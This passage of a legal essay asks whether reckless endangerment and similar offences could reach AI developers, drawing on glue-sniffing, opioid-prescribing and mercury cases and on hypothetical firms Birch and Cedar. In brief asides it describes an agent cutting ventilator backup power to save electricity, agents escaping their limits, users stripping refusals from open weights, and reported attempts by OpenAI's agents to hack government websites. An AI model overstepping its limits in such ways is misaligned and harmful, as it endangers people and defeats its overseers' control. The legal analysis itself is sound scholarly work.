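Bishop also quotes a 1989 legislative analysis, which describes the new offence as covering conduct that "creates a substantial risk that a criminal act will result". A prosecutor could use this wording against a developer whose model helps criminals. But the analysis compares the offence with reckless driving, so the legislators may have been thinking of a later crime by the same defendant.

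### The Scottish shopkeepers

In *Khaliq v HM Advocate* (1983), prosecutors accused a Glasgow shopkeeper of selling glue to children aged between eight and 15 for them to inhale. Quimbee's *Khaliq v. Her Majesty's Advocate* records that he supplied tins, tubes and plastic bags along with the glue. He objected that selling glue was not a crime in Scotland. The High Court let the charge go ahead and did not accept that the children's decision to inhale the fumes cleared him. *Liston Pacitti v HMA* (2019), a later sentencing decision, describes the offence as culpable and reckless conduct and reports a three-year sentence. After the trial, the Home Secretary, Leon Brittan, told Parliament that Scottish common law went further on this point than English law, according to Hansard's *Solvent abuse*.

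*Ulhaq v HM Advocate* (1990) extended the rule beyond children and kits. This shopkeeper sold solvents in their ordinary containers, and some of his customers were adults. The court held that he could still be guilty because he knew his customers were buying the solvents to inhale.

Both men knew their customers were going to inhale what they sold. Khaliq could see that his customer was a child, and he supplied a plastic bag to inhale from, which nobody needs for repairs. The purpose of Ulhaq's goods was less obvious, so the case against him depended more on what he knew about the buyers. Plenty of hardware shops must have sold the same products to strangers, knowing in general that some people sniff them, and neither decision made that a crime.

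Prosecutors also seem to have used the rule sparingly. A minister told Parliament that in five years nobody in Scotland had a charge proved with the reckless supply of solvents as the main offence, although the broader category of reckless conduct may include a few such cases (Hansard, 1997).

### Dr Li and his patients

Stan Li ran a weekend pain clinic in Queens, New York. He took cash, saw 94 patients on one day in January 2011, and wrote more than 21,000 prescriptions for controlled drugs in about four years. Two patients, Joseph Haeg and Nicholas Rappold, died after taking far more than he had prescribed. In 2014 a jury convicted him of manslaughter for those deaths and of recklessly endangering six other patients. Three of the endangerment convictions were first-degree and three were second-degree, according to the DEA's *Doctor Convicted Of Manslaughter And Reckless Endangerment* (2014).

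Most of the patients Li was charged with endangering survived. The Associated Press' *NYC Doctor on Trial in Patients' Overdose Deaths* (2014) reported that the endangerment charges concerned two further patients who had died and several who had survived. Each of the seven charges was about a different patient, and the jury acquitted Li of one, so at least four of the six convictions must concern survivors. One patient who died, Michael Cornetta, had overdosed at least twice while Li was prescribing for him and died about three months after the last prescription, according to the DEA's *Doctor Arrested For Illegally Selling Prescriptions To Overdose Victim*. By charging endangerment, prosecutors avoided having to prove that Li's pills killed him.

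Li had been warned about some of these patients. Prosecutors said that other doctors telephoned him after each of Elizabeth Cranmore's five overdoses. Grace Papazian's relatives wrote to tell him that she was trading her pills for heroin, and her father went to the clinic to beg him to stop. The defence answered that the patients were "very good liars" (Peltz, 2014, *NY doctor convicted of manslaughter in 2 overdoses*).

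In *People v Stan XuHui Li* (2017), the Appellate Division, First Department, upheld the endangerment convictions. It treated each offense as a continuing crime because the danger to the patient had built up over a course of prescriptions. Li did not contest these convictions in the state's highest court, which considered only the two deaths.

Nobody had told Li that Haeg or Rappold was an addict. Six of the seven judges still upheld the manslaughter convictions, because a jury could infer his knowledge from signs such as Haeg's early returns for more pills, and from the way Li treated patients generally. Judge Wilson dissented. He accepted that Li was "grotesquely reckless" and could foresee that some patient would die, but he did not accept that Li could foresee these two deaths. He thought the majority's reasoning would make every heroin dealer guilty of manslaughter when a customer fatally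 overdosed. The majority replied that it too required Li to have been aware of the risk to Haeg and Rappold specifically.

In these supply cases, the person who misuses the product is also the person in danger. A terrorist's victims did not choose the risk, which makes the supplier's conduct look worse, but the harm is also one step further removed from what the supplier did. Another of Li's patients, David Laffer, shot and killed four people while robbing a pharmacy for painkillers. The jury convicted Li of selling Laffer prescriptions, but every endangerment count concerned a patient, not the people in the pharmacy.

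### From known patients to anonymous users

A developer's knowledge of its users is mostly statistical. Suppose a hosted model has 50 million users and one in a million, or about 50 people, wants to poison somebody. The developer can be almost certain that it has some such users, but any particular user is very unlikely to be one. Khaliq, by contrast, could expect almost every child who bought a kit to use it.

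This gap might defeat a manslaughter prosecution, at least under the approach in *Li*. It matters less for endangerment, since the victims can be anonymous too. If the model would help even five of the 50 succeed, people are in danger.

The gap weakens the comparison with the Scottish cases more when the jury considers whether the risk was justified. Almost all the model's other users want help with essays, code or recipes, while glue sold in a bag with a tube has no legitimate use. The Scottish cases therefore apply best to a company that trains a model to stop refusing requests and advertises it to people who want to make poisons. They apply less well to an ordinary general-purpose model, which is more like a tin of glue on a hardware shop's shelf.

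But a developer cannot justify every risk by pointing to the model's overall usefulness. If the developer could easily have removed the model's knowledge of poisons without making it worse at essays or recipes, the jury should ask what benefit came from leaving that knowledge in. Similarly, Li's patients may well have been in pain, but the prosecution's expert testified that 180 of his prescriptions had no medical basis.

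Charging a developer as an accomplice to its users' crimes would be harder. *Artificial Guilt*, a Just Security guide for practising lawyers, gives the example of FedEx, which prosecutors charged in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial. The guide concludes that knowledge and indifference together are generally not enough, because an accomplice must intend to help the crime. Endangerment avoids this problem because the developer answers for its own recklessness. A defence lawyer would object that this lets prosecutors get round a rule that protects couriers and telephone companies from answering for their customers' crimes. The objection has some merit, and only the requirement of a gross departure from lawful behaviour would stop such prosecutions from spreading.

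### Maryland's exemption for products

Maryland's main endangerment provision, section 3-204 of the Criminal Law Article, forbids reckless conduct that creates a substantial risk of death or serious physical injury to another person, but exempts conduct involving "the manufacture, production, or sale of a product or commodity". The exemption dates from the original act of 1989, and Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 3-204* shows it still in place, alongside a separate exemption for motor vehicles. Shank and Quinter's *Criminal Law* (2004), a bill to repeal the vehicle exemption, would not have changed the product exemption.

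Maryland's exemption suggests that its legislators expected the general words of the offence to reach manufacturers, because legislators rarely exempt something they think a law does not cover. That helps a prosecutor in a state such as Pennsylvania, where the offence has no such exemption. The evidence is only modest, because Maryland's legislators may have added the exemption just to reassure businesses, and their view cannot settle what Pennsylvania's legislators meant. In Maryland itself, the legislature fairly plainly did not want this crime to govern the safety of lawful products.

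Whether an AI model is a product or commodity is an open question. In the carfentanil case, Nazarian quoted a law dictionary that defines a commodity as tangible goods, as opposed to services, and a product as something distributed commercially that is usually tangible. Under those definitions, a hosted model looks like a service and falls outside the exemption. A file of weights is closer to a product, especially if the company sells it, although it is intangible.

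A free download is not a sale, but the exemption also applies to any conduct "involving" "production", whether or not anyone pays. Cedar could argue that this covers publishing weights it has just produced. The prosecutor would answer that the charge concerns the publishing, and that giving away a file to everyone is not commercial distribution.

Nazarian's decision relied more on the legislature's purpose than on dictionary definitions. The court held that the exemption did not protect the dealer because her trade was illegal, and it agreed with the trial judge that the legislature had meant to protect legitimate businesses. The trial judge's examples were a tractor maker and a doctor who prescribes opioids in moderation. A doctor provides a service, so this reading could cover a hosted model too. Releasing a model is generally lawful, so a developer would probably win in Maryland on this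 ground. If the state banned the release of certain models, a developer who released one would be in much the same position as the carfentanil dealer.

### Hosted models and open weights

Suppose Cedar could offer its model either as a hosted service or as open weights, and that 20 people will try to use it for a killing. On the hosted service, filters block 15 of them and Cedar's staff close the accounts of four more in time, leaving one. With open weights, all 20 can train the model to drop its refusals, and Cedar will never know about them. If the 20 are equally capable, the hosted release carries a twentieth of the risk of the open one.

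A company that hosts a model can also learn how people are using it. If Cedar's staff read a user's questions about poisoning his wife and leave his account open, Cedar knows about him roughly what Li knew about Cranmore. The prosecutor could use the Appellate Division's idea of a continuing crime to charge the whole period in which Cedar kept answering him. So if a company neglects to use the control that makes a hosted model safer, it can be easier to convict.

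When a model's weights are open, the prosecutor can rely only on what Cedar knew on release day. Cedar would cite *People v. Pinckney*, in which New York's courts threw out homicide charges against a man who had sold heroin and the means to inject it. New York's highest court later explained that the buyer's injection was remote from the sale and depended on events beyond the seller's control. Cedar could make the same argument about a stranger downloading the weights and misusing them a year later.

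Cedar gave up its control deliberately. Nelson Minor had no control over the shotgun once his brother was holding it, but his crime was handing it over. *Pinckney* was a homicide case, where remoteness weakens the causal link. In an endangerment case, the release is more dangerous because nobody can recall the weights. Cedar would do better to argue that open weights have benefits a hosted service lacks. For example, a hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone.

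### Dangers that need no wrongdoer

Sometimes nobody misuses the model. A hospital might tell an AI agent to cut its electricity bill, and the agent might switch off the backup power for the ventilators. There is no second person to blame for freely choosing that outcome, and the law does not treat a machine's output as a free choice.

The nearest precedent may be *People v. Knoller*, which Just Security discusses. Two large dogs killed a woman in the hallway of a San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had threatened people or other dogs, or gotten out of control, about 30 times before. Several people had warned their owner, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them, but she still walked them without muzzles. The California Supreme Court held that murder by implied malice requires awareness of endangering another person's life. Although the case is about a death, an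 endangerment prosecutor would want evidence like the earlier incidents, and a developer's records of its agents escaping their limits would be similar.

Without such a record, a prosecutor may have more trouble with an autonomous agent than with a misused model, because a developer can plausibly say it didn't know what the agent would do. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

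### Can a designer foresee every misuse?

Developers object that people can misuse a general-purpose tool in more ways than any designer can foresee. Meta has raised a version of this objection in Italy. The premise is correct, and it would be unjust to convict a company because someone misused its model in a way no tester had thought of. The Code already prevents this by requiring awareness of the risk. Maryland's courts don't require awareness, because Murphy's opinion in *Minor* judges recklessness objectively, but a jury there would still have to find a gross departure from lawful behaviour.

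The objection is much weaker when the developer has tested for a particular misuse and found that it works. Suppose Cedar's own chemists ask the model to help them make a nerve agent, it corrects the mistakes that had kept them from succeeding, and the managers read the report before publishing the weights. The charge would be about this misuse, so it does not matter how many others the managers failed to imagine. They also need not know who will misuse the model or when, because on the reasoning in *Roth*, that sort of detail belongs to a homicide charge.

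Such a test shows what the model can do, but not that anyone will ask it to. Khaliq dealt with his customers face to face, but Cedar's prosecutor would need some evidence of demand. The best source might be the logs of an earlier hosted model, which would show how many people had asked for the same help and how persistently they had tried to get past a refusal.

This reply also gives companies a reason not to test. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects the threat of civil liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The threat of prison would presumably discourage them more. A company that skips a test because it suspects the result may still be aware of the risk, but a prosecutor would have to prove that suspicion without a test report.

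## What else would an American prosecutor have to overcome?

A prosecutor who could prove the danger and the recklessness would still need an offence that applies where the developer works. Neither federal law nor California law, the obvious places to look, appears to contain a general endangerment offence.

### Federal law and California

Under the federal statutes on hazardous waste and water pollution, a company commits a felony if it breaks certain pollution rules knowing that this places someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but those statutes don't cover software. In 1971 a national commission proposed a federal criminal code with a reckless endangerment offence, which North Dakota's legislators later used as a model. Congress was still working on a code in 1984, according to Wechsler's foreword for the American Law Institute, but it has never passed one.

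The same foreword lists California among the places where legislators drafted a new code but failed to enact it. California still has separate crimes for reckless driving, endangering a child and firing a gun with gross negligence, much like the old laws that the Model Penal Code's drafters wanted to replace.

A Californian prosecutor has two substitutes, though neither fits well. Section 387 of the state's Penal Code punishes a company or manager who knows of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice and fails to report it promptly to the workplace safety agency and warn the affected employees. The offence doesn't require anyone to be hurt, but the danger must be one that an agency has authority to regulate, and a company that files the report and warns its staff can go on selling the product without breaking this section. The other substitute is public nuisance, which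 in California is a misdemeanour as well as a ground for a civil suit. A prosecutor could try to turn the state's civil claim over the Hugging Face attack into a criminal charge, but nuisance law developed to deal with problems like foul smells and blocked roads, and a court might well refuse to extend it that far.

This leaves the states that do have the offence, most of which are a long way from San Francisco.

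### When the danger is in another state

Suppose Birch's managers approve the release of their chatbot in San Francisco, and a prosecutor in Pittsburgh wants to charge them because people there use it. The *Territorial applicability* section of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes gives the state jurisdiction if the conduct or the result that forms an element of the crime occurs in Pennsylvania. The rule comes from section 1.03 of the Model Penal Code, and the Hawaii Revised Statutes also contain it.

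The prosecutor could first argue that Birch acted in Pennsylvania. Birch runs a hosted service, so it sends an answer to a phone in Pittsburgh each time somebody there asks a question, and that seems fair to call conduct in the state. The argument is harder to make against Cedar, which only uploaded a file of weights in California, because the person acting in Pittsburgh is whoever downloads the file there.

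Otherwise the prosecutor needs a result in Pennsylvania, and reckless endangerment requires no injury. A court could treat the danger itself as the result, which seems reasonable where a release "places" someone in danger. But Pennsylvania's statute also covers conduct that only "may place" someone in danger, which doesn't require anything to happen in Pennsylvania. So a prosecutor who relies on the result for jurisdiction probably has to prove that the release put a particular person or group in the state in actual danger, and loses the main advantage of the "may place" wording.

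New York's rule is less helpful. Its procedure law covers conduct elsewhere if the crime is a "result offense", one that requires a specific consequence, and it gives the victim's death in a homicide as the example. A court would have to decide whether a substantial risk counts as such a consequence. New York also claims jurisdiction over some out-of-state conduct meant to have an effect in New York, but a reckless developer doesn't intend the effect. The Maine Legislature's *Territorial applicability* is broader, because it requires only that the conduct or result have a "territorial relationship" to Maine.

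The Code has an exception that would matter a good deal to Californian companies. Under section 1.03(3), a state that relies only on a result within its borders cannot prosecute conduct elsewhere that would have been lawful if the result had occurred there too, unless the defendant caused the result purposely or knowingly. In a state that adopted this exception, Birch could point out that California has no endangerment offence. The prosecutor would answer that Birch has thousands of users in the state and was practically certain to endanger some of them, which is what the Code means by knowingly. Cedar has the better defence because its weights will probably never hurt anyone.

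The Alaskan decision in *Wheat v. State* (1987) quotes a commentator who thought that the effect on the state claiming jurisdiction must be "quite apparent". A 1 in 60 million risk to each resident would probably not fit that description. This problem does not arise if the people who approve a release work in a state that has the offence, such as New York or Washington.

Even with jurisdiction, the prosecutor might not get the managers into court. The Constitution requires states to hand over fugitives, but the Supreme Court has long held that a person who was not in a state at the time of the crime is not a fugitive from it. California's governor may surrender someone who acted in California, but only if the act intentionally resulted in a crime elsewhere, and recklessness is hard to fit into that wording. A governor may also refuse, as New York's did in 2025 when Louisiana sought a doctor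 accused of prescribing abortion pills to a patient there. Although a court cannot jail a company, the prosecutor can bring one to court more easily, by serving a summons on its local agent.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

The Code defines "person" to include a corporation where relevant. Because a corporation acts only through people, the law needs a rule about whose acts and thoughts count. For ordinary crimes such as endangerment, section 2.07 of the Code requires that the board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence. A high managerial agent is an officer, or somebody else senior enough for their conduct to represent company policy. Pennsylvania follows the Code closely. New York does so for felonies, but for a misdemeanour the act of any employee doing their job is enough. Second-degree reckless endangerment is a misdemeanour,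 so a prosecutor there could attribute it to the company through a fairly junior engineer.

Another problem is that the relevant facts in a large company may be spread among people who never speak to one another. Suppose a tester at Birch knows that the chatbot recommends a fatal combination of drugs but assumes that somebody will fix it. An analyst in another building knows that 40,000 users take one of the drugs. The executive who approves the release knows neither fact. Birch as a whole has all the information, but nobody there has decided to run the risk.

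In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the trial judge told the jury to treat the combined knowledge of the bank's employees as the bank's own. A federal appeals court approved that instruction in 1987, partly because a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing up its work.

The highest court in Massachusetts refused to do the same for recklessness. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), a nursing home resident who was supposed to wear an alarm bracelet left through the front door in her wheelchair, fell down the steps and died. Someone had left the bracelet off her treatment sheet. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter by adding together the failings of several employees. The court held that the company could be guilty only if at least one employee was. This seems the better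 rule for endangerment because, although facts held by different people can be added together, several people who each overlook part of a risk have not consciously disregarded it.

So Birch would probably avoid conviction, unless the executive had deliberately avoided asking. An email from the tester to the executive would change the result. Developers that make a senior person read the test results before each release are therefore easier to prosecute, although they are presumably less likely to release a lethal model by accident.

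An executive who knowingly approves a dangerous release can be personally guilty too. Under the Code, people are responsible for what they do on a company's behalf as if they had done it for themselves, but a chief executive is not guilty just for being in charge. Federal food and drug law is harsher, and an executive can be guilty without knowing about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem.

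### The Pymm thermometer factory

New York prosecutors have convicted a company and its managers of endangering people through the way they ran the business. The company, Pymm Thermometer, made thermometers in Brooklyn. *People v. Pymm* (Wachtler, 1990) describes federal inspections between 1981 and 1984 that found workers without gloves or respirators on a floor contaminated with mercury. Inspectors warned the two managers, William and Edward Pymm, and cited the company twice.

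In 1985 inspectors learned that the company was also running a secret operation in the cellar, where workers crushed broken thermometers to recover the mercury. William Pymm at first denied that it existed. The cellar had almost no ventilation, and the level of mercury vapour was nearly five times the federal limit. One worker, Vidal Rodriguez, fed the glass crusher for months without a respirator. Medical experts later attributed his brain damage to the mercury.

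A jury convicted the Pymms, their company and a sister company of conspiracy, falsifying records, assaulting Rodriguez and second-degree reckless endangerment. The endangerment count covered the employees of both companies, whether or not the mercury had made them ill. The trial judge threw out all the convictions because, in the judge's view, federal law governed workplace safety, and also thought the evidence of endangerment too weak. Harwood, writing for the appeal court in 1989, disagreed on both points and held that the jury could find that the defendants had recklessly created a substantial risk "by the manner in which they conducted their business". The state's highest court affirmed that decision in 1990.

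*Pymm* is probably the best American precedent for charging a developer, since a business decision endangered a whole group of people. But the jury knew that one of those people had brain damage. The prosecutors could also compare the vapour in the cellar with a legal limit. No statute limits how often a chatbot may recommend a fatal dose, so a jury in Birch's case would have to decide for itself what rate was too high.

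Without a death or injury, the prosecution would rely heavily on what the managers read and how they responded. The closest equivalent to the inspectors' warnings would be an internal test report followed by a decision to release anyway. Emails showing that a fix would have taken two days would help, as would evidence that the company broke its own published safety policy. Evidence of concealment may be the most damaging. If Birch deleted the drug results from its public safety report, a jury could infer that its managers understood how serious the results were, just as the Pymms' jury could draw an inference from the hidden cellar.

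Such evidence doesn't always persuade a jury, even after a death. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died when a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire, and argued that executives had known of the flaw and left it alone to save money. The jury acquitted. Just Security concludes from the case that convictions are hard to win, but that prosecutors can at least bring such a charge where a company knew of a grave risk and departed substantially from accepted safety standards. That departure would be harder to show against an AI developer, because the industry has few accepted standards.

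### What would a conviction cost?

In New York, second-degree reckless endangerment carries up to 364 days in jail for a person and normally a fine of up to $5,000 for a company. In Pennsylvania, the maximum is two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. According to its securities filing, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or roughly $5,000 every two seconds.

A prosecutor could charge a separate count for each person in danger, as New York did with Dr Li's patients. If a court accepted 1,000 counts and imposed the maximum on each, the fine would be $5 million, or about 39 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Deaths do not necessarily make the fine much larger. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire and was fined about $3.5 million.

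New York and Pennsylvania also allow a fine of up to double what the offender gained from the crime. If Birch made $40 million from its chatbot before fixing the fault, the maximum could in theory rise to $80 million. Birch would reply that it earned nearly all of this money from good answers, and that its gain from the crime was only what it saved by not delaying the release. If gain means profit, a company that is losing money may have none, and Anthropic reported an operating loss for the same quarter. A developer that gives its weights away may have gained nothing a court can measure. The Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum fine, so the prosecutor would also have to prove the gain beyond reasonable doubt.

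The threat of jail for an executive is therefore much more serious than the ordinary fine for the company, but unlike the fine, it depends on getting the executive into court.

### Is the offence too vague?

The Constitution's due process guarantee requires criminal laws to be clear enough that ordinary people can know what they forbid and that police and prosecutors don't make up the rules themselves. Birch would argue that nobody could work out from the words "substantial risk" how many errors a medical chatbot may make. Critics of Italy's new offence make a similar complaint.

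A vagueness challenge to the whole statute would almost certainly fail. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that referred to a "serious potential risk of physical injury", mainly because judges had to apply the phrase to an imaginary, typical version of a crime. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that ask a jury to apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and dozens of criminal statutes use such terms. The need to prove recklessness also helps the prosecutor, because someone who knows of a grave danger has less reason to complain of surprise.

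Birch could argue more narrowly that nobody had ever applied the offence to software. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the Supreme Court reversed the trespass convictions of Black students who sat at a lunch counter in South Carolina, because the state's courts had unexpectedly extended the law. The statute forbade entering land after a warning not to, and the courts had applied it to people who stayed after being told to leave. A developer might say that a prosecution over an AI model would be just as unexpected.

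The comparison is weak for Birch. A court could treat releasing a product as "conduct" without stretching the word, and a defendant is not excused for inventing a new way to commit an old crime. Managers who have read that their chatbot can kill its users hardly need a precedent as warning. Cedar has a better case. Its managers believe there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of a catastrophe, and they cannot tell from the statutes or the decided cases whether that is substantial. I expect a judge would take the objection seriously there, perhaps by reading the offence narrowly instead of striking it down.

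### Is publishing weights protected speech?

Cedar would also invoke the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that it probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the weights. Engineers can read and discuss one another's algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights with object code, the form of a program that only a machine reads. On their account, a federal appeals court declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, a dispute over the publication of encryption software.

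The comparison seems right, but the precedent is weak. *Bernstein* binds no court, and Mark and Scher acknowledge that the law on software is unsettled. They also favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so a developer's lawyers would read the same cases differently. Those lawyers could cite decisions in which two other appeals courts treated code as partly expressive. One of these decisions, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), would not help Cedar much. The court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was a form of speech, but it still upheld an order against posting the program online because the order targeted what the program did.

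Mark and Scher are mainly concerned with licensing, under which a developer would need permission before a release. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance. A prosecution avoids that objection because it comes after the release, and an endangerment statute doesn't single out speech. A state can still violate the First Amendment, however, by punishing people for what they have already published. If a court thought the prosecutor was really objecting to the information in the model, it might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a narrowly tailored law and a compelling public interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. But that ban applied to people who knowingly helped a designated group, while Cedar published a file for everyone.

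The free speech argument may be stronger for Birch, although its release is easier to prosecute in other respects, because a chatbot's answers are words that people read. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to produce, partly because listeners have a right to receive it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, and worried that a duty to check every book would inhibit free speech. The prosecutor would stress that the publisher had not known of the mistake, while Birch had a report describing the fault. The charge would concern Birch's decision to sell a defective service, whatever opinions the chatbot might express.

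### Does federal law displace the state offence?

Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so, when Congress has taken over regulation of a whole field, or when the two conflict. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any statute that generally displaces state AI laws. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's criminal code.

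General criminal statutes are also safer from this kind of challenge than laws written for AI. The Pymms argued that federal workplace rules left no room for a state prosecution. Wachtler rejected this argument because criminal law punishes conduct that society condemns wherever it happens, rather than setting workplace safety standards, and because the federal penalties were a minimum that states could add to. The Illinois Supreme Court had reached the same conclusion in a case where prosecutors charged a wire manufacturer's officers with reckless conduct after 42 employees were exposed to poisonous substances, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *People v. Chicago Magnet Wire Corp* (1991).

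Harwood accepted that an employer might obey all the federal standards and still deserve prosecution for recklessly harming its workers. By the same reasoning, a developer could pass a federal safety audit and still face a charge in Pittsburgh.

But *Pymm* does not guarantee that result for AI. Wachtler relied partly on a clause in the workplace statute that preserved employers' duties and liabilities under state law. A future AI statute might have no such clause, or might expressly bar states from punishing anyone for releasing a model that a federal agency has approved. The House's 2025 moratorium exempted laws with criminal penalties, which suggests that even supporters of a single national policy did not want to stop ordinary prosecutions.

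An older federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, might give Birch a defence now. It protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides, which is why a website is usually not responsible for its users' posts. It also overrides inconsistent state law, including criminal law. But Birch's own model composes the medical advice, so it is hard to argue that somebody else provided it. The defence would be stronger for a site that only hosts Cedar's weights for download.

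### The Florida investigation

Florida's investigation of OpenAI is the only known criminal investigation of a frontier developer over what its chatbot told a user, and it relies on accomplice liability rather than reckless endangerment. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) explains that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it, provided that someone commits or attempts it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges over the shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that he alleged the chatbot gave the suspect specific advice on weapons, timing and location, and that he was considering whether the corporation itself could be liable.

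Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for charts of its executives and managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. Those records could help show who at the company knew what. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, called the shooting a tragedy but said the company was not responsible for it, according to Fortune (2026).

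OpenAI does not appear to have been charged as of early December 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office said the criminal investigation was ongoing when it announced its civil suit in June, and Rohrer still mentioned the possibility of charges in late September. That month Uthmeier was pushing for a new law that would impose heavy fines and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. He may doubt that existing law is enough, though he could simply want stronger penalties.

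To use the aiding theory, the prosecutor must show that a person at OpenAI meant to help with a crime. Just Security contrasts the FedEx case with that of Backpage, a classified ads website whose staff edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Three of its officers were convicted at trial of offences that required an intention to promote or facilitate illegal activity. Nothing made public about OpenAI resembles this, and a company that answers a gunman's questions the same way it answers everyone else's looks more like FedEx.

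Another Florida offence would avoid the problem. Under section 784.05 of the state's statutes, it is a misdemeanour to expose someone to injury through "culpable negligence", which Florida's courts treat as something close to recklessness, even if no injury follows. The maximum sentence is only 60 days in jail. In a case where two people died, a prosecutor would look for a more serious charge, such as manslaughter, and would then have to prove that the chatbot's answers helped to cause the deaths.

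For these reasons, a conviction in Florida would be weak evidence about Birch. The jury would not have to estimate how likely it was that a user would kill someone, because one allegedly did. It would be judging particular conversations, and it could convict a company over them even if releasing the model had been perfectly reasonable. An acquittal would be equally hard to interpret, since the jury might have thought the release reckless but the gunman solely to blame.

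Florida's civil case raises the question of danger more directly. In September, Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face attack and attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites. The judge may therefore have to decide how dangerous OpenAI's future models would be before anyone has used them, but would not have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

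## Do endangerment laws in other countries reach further?

California has no general endangerment offence, but prosecutors in London, Paris and Toronto can charge people with creating a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto. Prosecutors in the Australian state of Victoria can also bring such charges, under a law that uses nearly the same words as the Model Penal Code but allows much longer prison sentences.

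### Public nuisance in England and Wales

Section 78 of the *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022* replaced the old common law crime of public nuisance. A person commits the new offence if their act "creates a risk of, or causes, serious harm" to the public or a section of it, and they intend that consequence or are reckless about it. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison and an unlimited fine.

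Serious harm includes loss of property and serious inconvenience as well as death, injury and disease, so section 78 is wider than section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code. Releasing a model that could shut down the payment system for a week without physically hurting anybody might fall within the English offence.

Recklessness is also easier to prove in English law. Under *R v G*, a 2003 House of Lords decision, defendants are reckless if they know of a risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances they know about, to take it. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the risk was substantial or that taking it was a gross departure from ordinary conduct. Suppose Cedar published its weights from London, with the same 1 in 2,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Its managers know the figure, so the jury would mainly have to decide whether the benefits of publishing made the risk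 reasonable.

Birch may have a better defence in England than Cedar does. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords held that a man who had posted hundreds of racist packages to individuals had not committed a public nuisance, because each package affected only the person who opened it. Birch could make the same argument about its chatbot, which gives each bad answer to one user in private. The prosecutor would reply that Birch made a single decision that exposed all its users at once. The prosecutor's argument seems better, but the courts have not yet had to apply *Rimmington* to a product with a hidden fault.

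The old common-law crime of public nuisance did not require an injury. In *R v Vantandillo* (1815), the court jailed a woman for carrying a child with smallpox along a public road, without proof that anyone had caught the disease. Prosecutors have used the new statutory offence largely against protesters. Doughty Street Chambers' *The use of the new statutory public nuisance offence to prosecute political and environmental protest* mentions a press report of at least 201 such charges by the end of 2022. Two climate protesters climbed the bridge at Dartford that October and closed it for about 40 hours. One was sentenced to three years and the other to two years and seven months. Because they caused actual disruption, their case gives little guidance on how large a risk has to be when nothing has happened yet.

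Section 78 also has a defence of "reasonable excuse", which the defendant must prove. Cedar would argue that researchers and small companies need open models. But Cedar was reckless only if it was unreasonable to take the risk, so a jury that reached this defence would already have decided that it was, and the same argument would be unlikely to change its mind. The defence might be more useful to a company that had relied on official advice, for instance if the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model and raised no objection.

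To convict a company of a crime like this, and not just its managers, English courts have traditionally required proof that somebody senior enough to be its "directing mind" had the guilty state of mind. For DeepMind, that person might be in London or at its parent company in California. If the person were in California, the defence would also dispute whether the act took place in England.

### Health and safety law and the Science Museum

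An older English offence requires no guilty mind. Section 3(1) of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses so that, "so far as is reasonably practicable", they do not expose people they do not employ to risks to their health or safety. The prosecutor has to prove only that people were exposed to a risk, and the employer then has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

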